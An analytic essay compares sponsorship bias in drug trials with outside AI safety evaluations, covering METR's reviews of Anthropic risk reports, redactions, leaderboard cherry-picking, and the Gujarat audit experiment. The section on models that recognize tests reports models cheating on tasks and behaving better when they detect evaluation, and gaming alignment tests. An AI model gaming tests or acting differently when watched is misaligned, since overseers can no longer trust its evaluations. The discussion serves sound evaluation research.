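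Time has also been a constraint. In April 2025, METR reported that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and only with simple harnesses, and that more elicitation would probably improve the results. Given that warning, readers could treat the scores as a minimum. A drug company that compares its own drug with a competitor's has little reason to warn readers that the competitor's dose may have been too low.

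### Private leaderboard tests and the funding of FrontierMath

Developers want high scores on leaderboards of general ability, so they are tempted to report the best of many tests. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

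Picking the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every vote is genuine. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. A company that tested only one version would get no such advantage. Drug companies gain in the same way when they publish only their successful trials.

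The 27 versions were presumably not equally good, though, and choosing the best of several designs is ordinary product development. Only the part of the score due to luck is misleading, and new votes after the release would gradually remove that part. The site's operators disputed the criticism and argued that a company is not treated unfairly when another company submits more tests. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which makes competing models, so they had a stake in the question too.

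In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. It disclosed OpenAI's funding only on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership sooner and that it should have negotiated harder to be able to do so. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

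There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 percent of the problems. This lower score does not show that the first one was false, because the model, the computing power and the set of problems had all changed. Still, for six weeks readers had no way of knowing that a company whose models would be evaluated on the test had paid for it.

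### A company's summary and its private estimate

Spin is harder to find in AI evaluations, because outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a company's public wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a possible example. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

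METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This is a mild case. The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, and Anthropic had a reason to think the real number was lower. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean a comfortable margin, when according to the private report there might have been none. Many of the drug papers with spin went further and recommended a treatment that had failed its main test.

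Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said this was based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing does not show that METR's review changed the company's mind.

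### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had tested Anthropic's models since 2023 and later also began to check the company's written arguments about risk. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence, and both sides revised their documents during the process. Such revisions can correct mistakes or soften criticism, and readers who see only the final versions cannot tell which happened.

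METR (2026) again saw an unredacted version of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. It said it would publish an updated review if changes in Anthropic's revised public version materially affected METR's opinions. This gives readers some protection if a company gets a good review for one document and then publishes another.

In May 2026, METR (2026) said publicly that it did not think Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research adequately supported its conclusion. One of its objections was that a survey of how staff used the company's model provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR cited the survey's sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and earlier METR research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

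Five months later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

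Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report. The reviewers had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced an arrangement that gave METR much deeper access.

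### Employee-like access

Anthropic announced that arrangement on October 15, 2026. It had promised stronger outside assessment the month before and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would instead let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

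Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

Three terms matter most for bias:

- **Payment.** METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It does use free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for the use of their models.
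- **Publication.** Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes.
- **Redaction.** Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories defined in advance. EconoTimes reports that the company itself decides whether something falls into one of them.

The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access"), lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of models as examples of these categories. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

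These terms are better for readers than those in many of the Danish drug trials, where the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. They are also better than the terms of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol four months earlier, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. But the right to comment on a redaction is only a partial remedy, because METR can tell readers that something important is missing but can't show them what it is.

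### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR began its first large project with deep access before the October announcement. From August 12 to October 29, it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

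Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows this judgment and some related public evidence. The benchmark index combines the results of many tests into one score.

| Measure | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
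| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own work speed | About 12 times |

The last figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A person can write code much faster and still wait just as long for a model to finish training.

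METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It was much less sure of this, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. They described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information in the post, which sounds broader than the limited categories the company had announced three weeks earlier.

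Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This reason is plausible, since publishing such details could make things worse if the danger is that AI progress is too fast. But it also suits the company commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor.

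METR's conclusion was less reassuring than what Anthropic had told the public in August, so the redactions do not seem to have made the assessment more flattering. But the redactions prevent other researchers from checking it. The public benchmark analysis is compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling, so METR's estimate of about a doubling rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different figure from the same material. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

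### The dispute over METR's independence

Critics disagree about whether an organization in METR's position can be independent. The writer SE Gyges disputed METR's independence in September 2026. *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, from flyingpenguin, calls the lack of independence in language model assessments the industry's biggest problem for anyone budgeting for risk.

METR's funding is a weak basis for this criticism. METR says it has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute support it, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments. METR does benefit from the free tokens, and describes their quantity as significant. With that much money it could presumably buy many of its own, but it cannot buy access to unreleased models or a company's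 internal records.

This dependence on access has not kept METR from criticizing the companies that grant it. METR received deeper access a few months after publishing its May review, which found Anthropic's argument inadequate. Its October review was harsh even though Anthropic could have blocked it. These reviews would probably not exist if developers cut off every critical evaluator, or if evaluators always gave in to keep their access.

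There is better evidence for a milder influence, and it comes from METR. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, the evaluators wrote that their need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of the pilot and some of their judgment calls. They gave several examples:

- They let companies leave the pilot silently.
- They set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.
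- They sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to their main assessment.
- They tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

METR stood by its conclusions despite these concessions. Leaving out a weakly supported, irrelevant claim can be good practice, and an evaluator with no ties to the company might do the same. But if evaluators apply that standard more strictly to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, the report will favor the company even if every sentence in it is true. METR's report also doesn't compare the four companies, so readers can't learn from it which one monitors its agents best.

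A reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This was probably truer of METR's early work than it is now, because Anthropic has publicly committed to outside assessment and would attract attention if it ended the arrangement. A smaller or less well-known evaluator would have less protection.

The published criticism also comes from a selected group of evaluations. A company that expects a bad review can refuse to take part, and outsiders may never find out. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that at METR's strictest level of secrecy, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a code name. There are good security reasons for this, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the evaluations METR began with those it published.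 Anthropic may be more willing than other developers to accept criticism, in which case its reviews are weak evidence of how evaluations go elsewhere.

Even a completely independent evaluator would have difficulty auditing AI safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, because companies do not make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety standards cannot develop if the public has to rely on opaque judgment. Readers of the redacted assessment that METR published six weeks later had to rely on a good deal of such judgment. An earlier METR statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says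 that the organization had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with that of bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks they supervise. The comparison fits the physical arrangements, such as desks and laptops, better than the terms of access, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. By December 15, 2026, Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to help evaluators who work inside AI developers, including how to pay for them, what they should be able to see and how to keep them independent.

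## Where the drug-trial evidence fails to transfer to AI safety evaluations

In both outside AI evaluations and company-funded drug trials, the company behind the product controls something the researchers need. But the two differ in too many other ways to apply Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27 directly to AI evaluations. The table lists eight differences. Its judgments rest mostly on reasoning, because nobody has measured these effects.

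| Difference from drug trials | Effect on bias | Effect on measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators may receive access instead of money | Less pressure from income, more from fear of losing access | Harder |
| "Favorable" has no fixed direction | Could go either way | Harder |
| Nobody can test an unreleased model without permission | More likely | Harder |
| Outsiders can repeat some tests after release | Less likely | Easier |
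| No general register or regulator's file exists | More likely | Harder |
| The model may change after the test | Slightly more likely | Harder |
| Security can justify withholding evidence | Slightly more likely | Harder |
| A model may recognize a test | No clear effect | Harder |

### Access instead of money

Outside evaluations usually happen because a developer agrees to them or pays for them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer controls the terms either way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically grant non-public access through individual contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

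An evaluator who takes no money from the developer avoids one source of bias, but access is harder to replace than money. Researchers who lose a drug company's support can seek a public grant and test the drug once it is on sale. The National Eye Institute, for example, funded a trial of ranibizumab. An evaluator who loses access to an unreleased model cannot get it elsewhere.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the independence of 12 African evaluation projects. They distinguished between deciding what to test and controlling the models, computing power and funding that the test requires. Evaluators who could only decide what to test were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to continue without a provider's approval as part of independence. They did not measure whether dependent evaluators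 reported more favorable results, but they cite Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

The drug evidence gives one reason to expect less bias in AI evaluations that rely on developer-granted access than in typical company drug trials. Nejstgaard and colleagues linked exaggerated benefits to the funder's influence over a trial, not to funding alone. Drug companies often design trials and analyze the data themselves. An AI developer has less influence than that when the evaluator chooses the tests, does the analysis and can publish without a veto, but many evaluators lack at least one of these freedoms.

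### Which result the developer wants

A drug company wants trials to show that its drug works and is safe. An AI developer may want high scores for ability and low scores for danger, but the same ability can be both useful and dangerous. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help both software companies and criminals, so a high score could help the developer sell the model or force the developer to restrict it. Researchers counting favorable evaluations would first have to decide which result the developer wanted in each case.

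Evaluators may also have reasons to find danger. An organization whose donors give because they worry about AI could attract more money and attention with an alarming result than a reassuring one. Kalkar and colleagues warn of capture by ideology as well as by industry, though they do not show that either has changed an evaluation's results.

If developers push toward reassurance and some evaluators push toward alarm, the two biases could cancel out on average, even if many individual reports were wrong. The biases of rival companies may have canceled out this way in the statin trials.

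### Comparison groups and registers

Cochrane could compare sponsored drug trials with independent ones. Unreleased AI models have no independent evaluations, because even government institutes need the developer's permission to test them. Evaluators without permission can test the released product, but their results are a poor comparison. Evaluators with special access can often read a model's raw reasoning or test it with fewer safeguards, so they may find more problems than outsiders do, which could hide a bias in the developer's favor.

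Releasing an AI model makes some claims about it easier to check. Anyone can repeat a test that requires only the public product, as Epoch AI did when it tested OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. Repeating a drug trial takes far more time and money. A developer that expects others to repeat its tests has less to gain from an inflated score. But outsiders cannot repeat an assessment of how a company monitors its own AI agents.

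Turner could identify missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a file on each one. AI evaluations have no such files, and new state laws only partly make up for this. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028. A California law passed in September 2026 lets organizations apply for official status as independent verifiers, but does not require developers to use them. As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, neither law creates a list of evaluations that developers started and then abandoned.

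### Model updates and withheld evidence

A drug on sale is normally the same compound that patients took in the trials, but AI developers update their models often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should reassess a model after each update and not assume that a result for one use applies to another.

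An evaluation can be outdated without being biased, but a developer could keep citing a good result for an earlier version of a model, or have outsiders test a version with stronger safeguards than the one it releases. Model updates also make these practices hard to prove, because a worse result in a later test may be due to a change in the model.

Security is a better reason for secrecy in AI than in most drug research, since publishing a full trial report does not make the drug more dangerous. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government AI institutes, recommends withholding three kinds of material:

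- test questions and answers that contain dangerous information, for example about weapons
- methods that evaluators used to get around a model's safeguards
- some ordinary test questions, because developers might train later models on them, deliberately or not

The guidance suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked a secret test, and share more with trusted institutions than with the public. It also recommends that they disclose their relationship with the developer.

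All three exceptions concern the content of a test more than its result. An evaluator can usually report that a model failed a weapons test without publishing the questions. Security can therefore be a good reason to withhold the evidence behind an overall conclusion, but it is a weak reason to withhold the conclusion itself. However, a developer might cite security to remove evidence that is merely embarrassing, and readers could not tell.

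### Models that recognize tests

AI models often recognize when they are being tested, according to Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). A model that recognizes a test may behave well in it and badly elsewhere. Monitoring the model in use could reveal this, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

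*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

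But models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behavior in similar situations in real use, and all six succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose changed its performance in opposite directions.

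Test recognition can affect a developer's own tests as much as an outsider's, so it is a source of error but not, by itself, of sponsorship bias. It does make outsiders more dependent on developers. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had records of real use, which an outside evaluator can usually get only from the company.

### How many evaluations a comparison would need

Suppose researchers overcame these problems, agreed on what counts as favorable, and compared evaluations that depended on developer-granted access with evaluations that did not. If 60 percent of the independent evaluations are favorable and the true risk ratio is 1.27, about 76 percent of the access-dependent evaluations will be favorable.

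The usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.60 and 0.762. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The formula gives 126, and a slightly more exact version gives 129, so the researchers would need about 130 evaluations in each group. They would need only about 30 per group to detect a risk ratio of 1.5, but about 440 to detect one of 1.15.

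Far fewer AI safety evaluations than drug trials seem to be available. METR lists 15 evaluations of its own, most of them partnerships with developers. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 advanced systems over two years, but that figure counts systems tested rather than published evaluations. Adan and colleagues found three published joint testing exercises by the international network of government institutes. The three figures add up to about 50. Other organizations publish evaluations too, and without a register nobody knows the total. Even if 50 evaluations divided evenly between the two groups, a study of them would have less than a one in four chance of detecting a ratio of 1.27.

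The formula also assumes that the evaluations are independent. When one organization tests several versions of a developer's model, it is likely to repeat its methods and mistakes. If evaluations came in clusters of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster, each group would need about 285 evaluations instead of 130.

Comparing developers' scores directly with outsiders' would avoid having to label each evaluation as favorable, but a single pair of scores is weak evidence of bias. In an example from the AAIMES Network, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 74 to 89 percent. If the developer reported 87 percent and an outsider found 83, chance could easily explain the gap.

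### The argument that technology research is more exposed than medicine

A lack of evidence for bias in AI evaluations is not reassuring. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology research faces a problem most other sciences do not, because the companies generate and control the data. A drug company usually has to run a trial to learn whether its product causes a particular harm. But a social media company collects data on its users every day, so it may discover a harm before anyone else and can keep the finding secret.

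Most of the examples concern Meta. Four employees told the US Congress that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual reality devices. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. In another case, academics waited almost two years for data that Meta had promised to share. After they had produced several papers, the data turned out to be missing nearly half of the users with identifiable political preferences.

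Publishing research plans in advance did not stop Meta from changing the platform being studied. Meta and outside academics had preregistered a set of studies of the 2020 US election, but Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content on the platform during the research. The journals' reviewers did not know about these measures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare them to fitting factories with air filters only while someone is measuring their pollution.

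They also object that Meta's researchers used a lenient standard for benefits and a strict one for harms. A 2010 study of users' well-being treated p-values below 0.1 as significant, while the election research adjusted its p-values for the number of outcomes tested. One result of the election research was a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The adjustment raised its p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers did not count it as significant. This example is weaker than the others because such adjustments are normal when a study tests many outcomes.

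Bak-Coleman and colleagues show several ways a company can influence research through its data, but do not measure whether the resulting bias is larger than in medicine. Drug companies also keep most of their raw data private. Medicine's main advantage is that a regulator can demand the data before a drug goes on sale.

The argument also applies better to some AI evaluations than to others. An evaluator with access to a model can generate new data by testing it, while someone studying a social media platform often cannot. But to find out how people misuse a model, or whether a company's monitoring works, the evaluator needs the company's records. Research on those questions is at least as exposed to company influence as research on social media.

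### The Gujarat audit experiment

For questions about a company's own conduct, auditing may be a better comparison than drug trials. An auditor checks what a company claims about itself, often using confidential records. Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders audit AI developers in this way. But several of these researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI and could benefit from the proposal.

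Auditing research also differs from the drug literature in having an experiment that randomly changed who chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution.

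Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Despite these strict rules, factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would typically have cost about $800 to do properly, and some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the usual system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

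1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but the visits were unannounced.
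4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories in the usual system, without warning the auditors. The table is calculated from the paper's estimates for eight pollutants.

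| Readings within the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Many false readings under the usual system were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For airborne particles, 73 percent of auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of back-checks. The auditors' share was 39 percent under the reformed system, so some false reporting probably continued.

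Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, such as cutting off electricity.

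Auditors in the usual system reported compliance about 1.26 times as often as those in the reformed system (84.5 percent compared with 66.9 percent). This ratio is close to Cochrane's 1.27 only by coincidence, but it shows that a modest risk ratio can accompany very serious misreporting. Auditors in the usual system reported only about a third as many violations as the back-checks found. Drug trials are not necessarily as unreliable, because better drugs or easier comparisons can produce the same ratio without any false reports.

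Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomized. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### What carries over to AI

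The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that the same auditors can report differently when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. The effect would probably not be the same size in AI evaluations. Gujarat's audits were cheap, and some auditors seem to have invented their readings. Nobody has shown that the main AI evaluators do anything similar. Factories also needed an audit to satisfy the regulator, which gave them a reason to buy a false one. An AI developer under no such obligation can decline an evaluation.

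Paying evaluators from a central pool would change little for one like METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments. The requirement that factories accept their assigned auditor is more relevant, because it stopped them from refusing a critical one. Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. A new evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of time or money.

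Back-checks could work for some AI evaluations. A second team could repeat a random sample of tests on the same version of the model, without telling the first team which ones. This would suit tests with fixed questions and clear scoring better than broad judgments about risk, which have no standard measurement to compare them with. Two honest teams can also get different results if one is better at drawing out the model's abilities.

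### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund for AI assessments, like Gujarat's central pool. Leading developers would pay into the fund, and the independent nonprofit running it would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies by their estimate. Assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period.

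Such a fund would help most where developers currently pay their evaluators. It would also give smaller evaluators income that does not depend on pleasing one client. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the initial funding, and their plan relies on companies' commitment. If contributions were voluntary, companies could threaten to withdraw them after a series of critical reports.

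The fund would not guarantee assessors access either. Koivula and Tlaie write that assessors must have enough access and suggest secure ways to provide it, but a fund could not make a developer admit the assessor the fund had chosen. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator told factories which auditor to use, and a factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.
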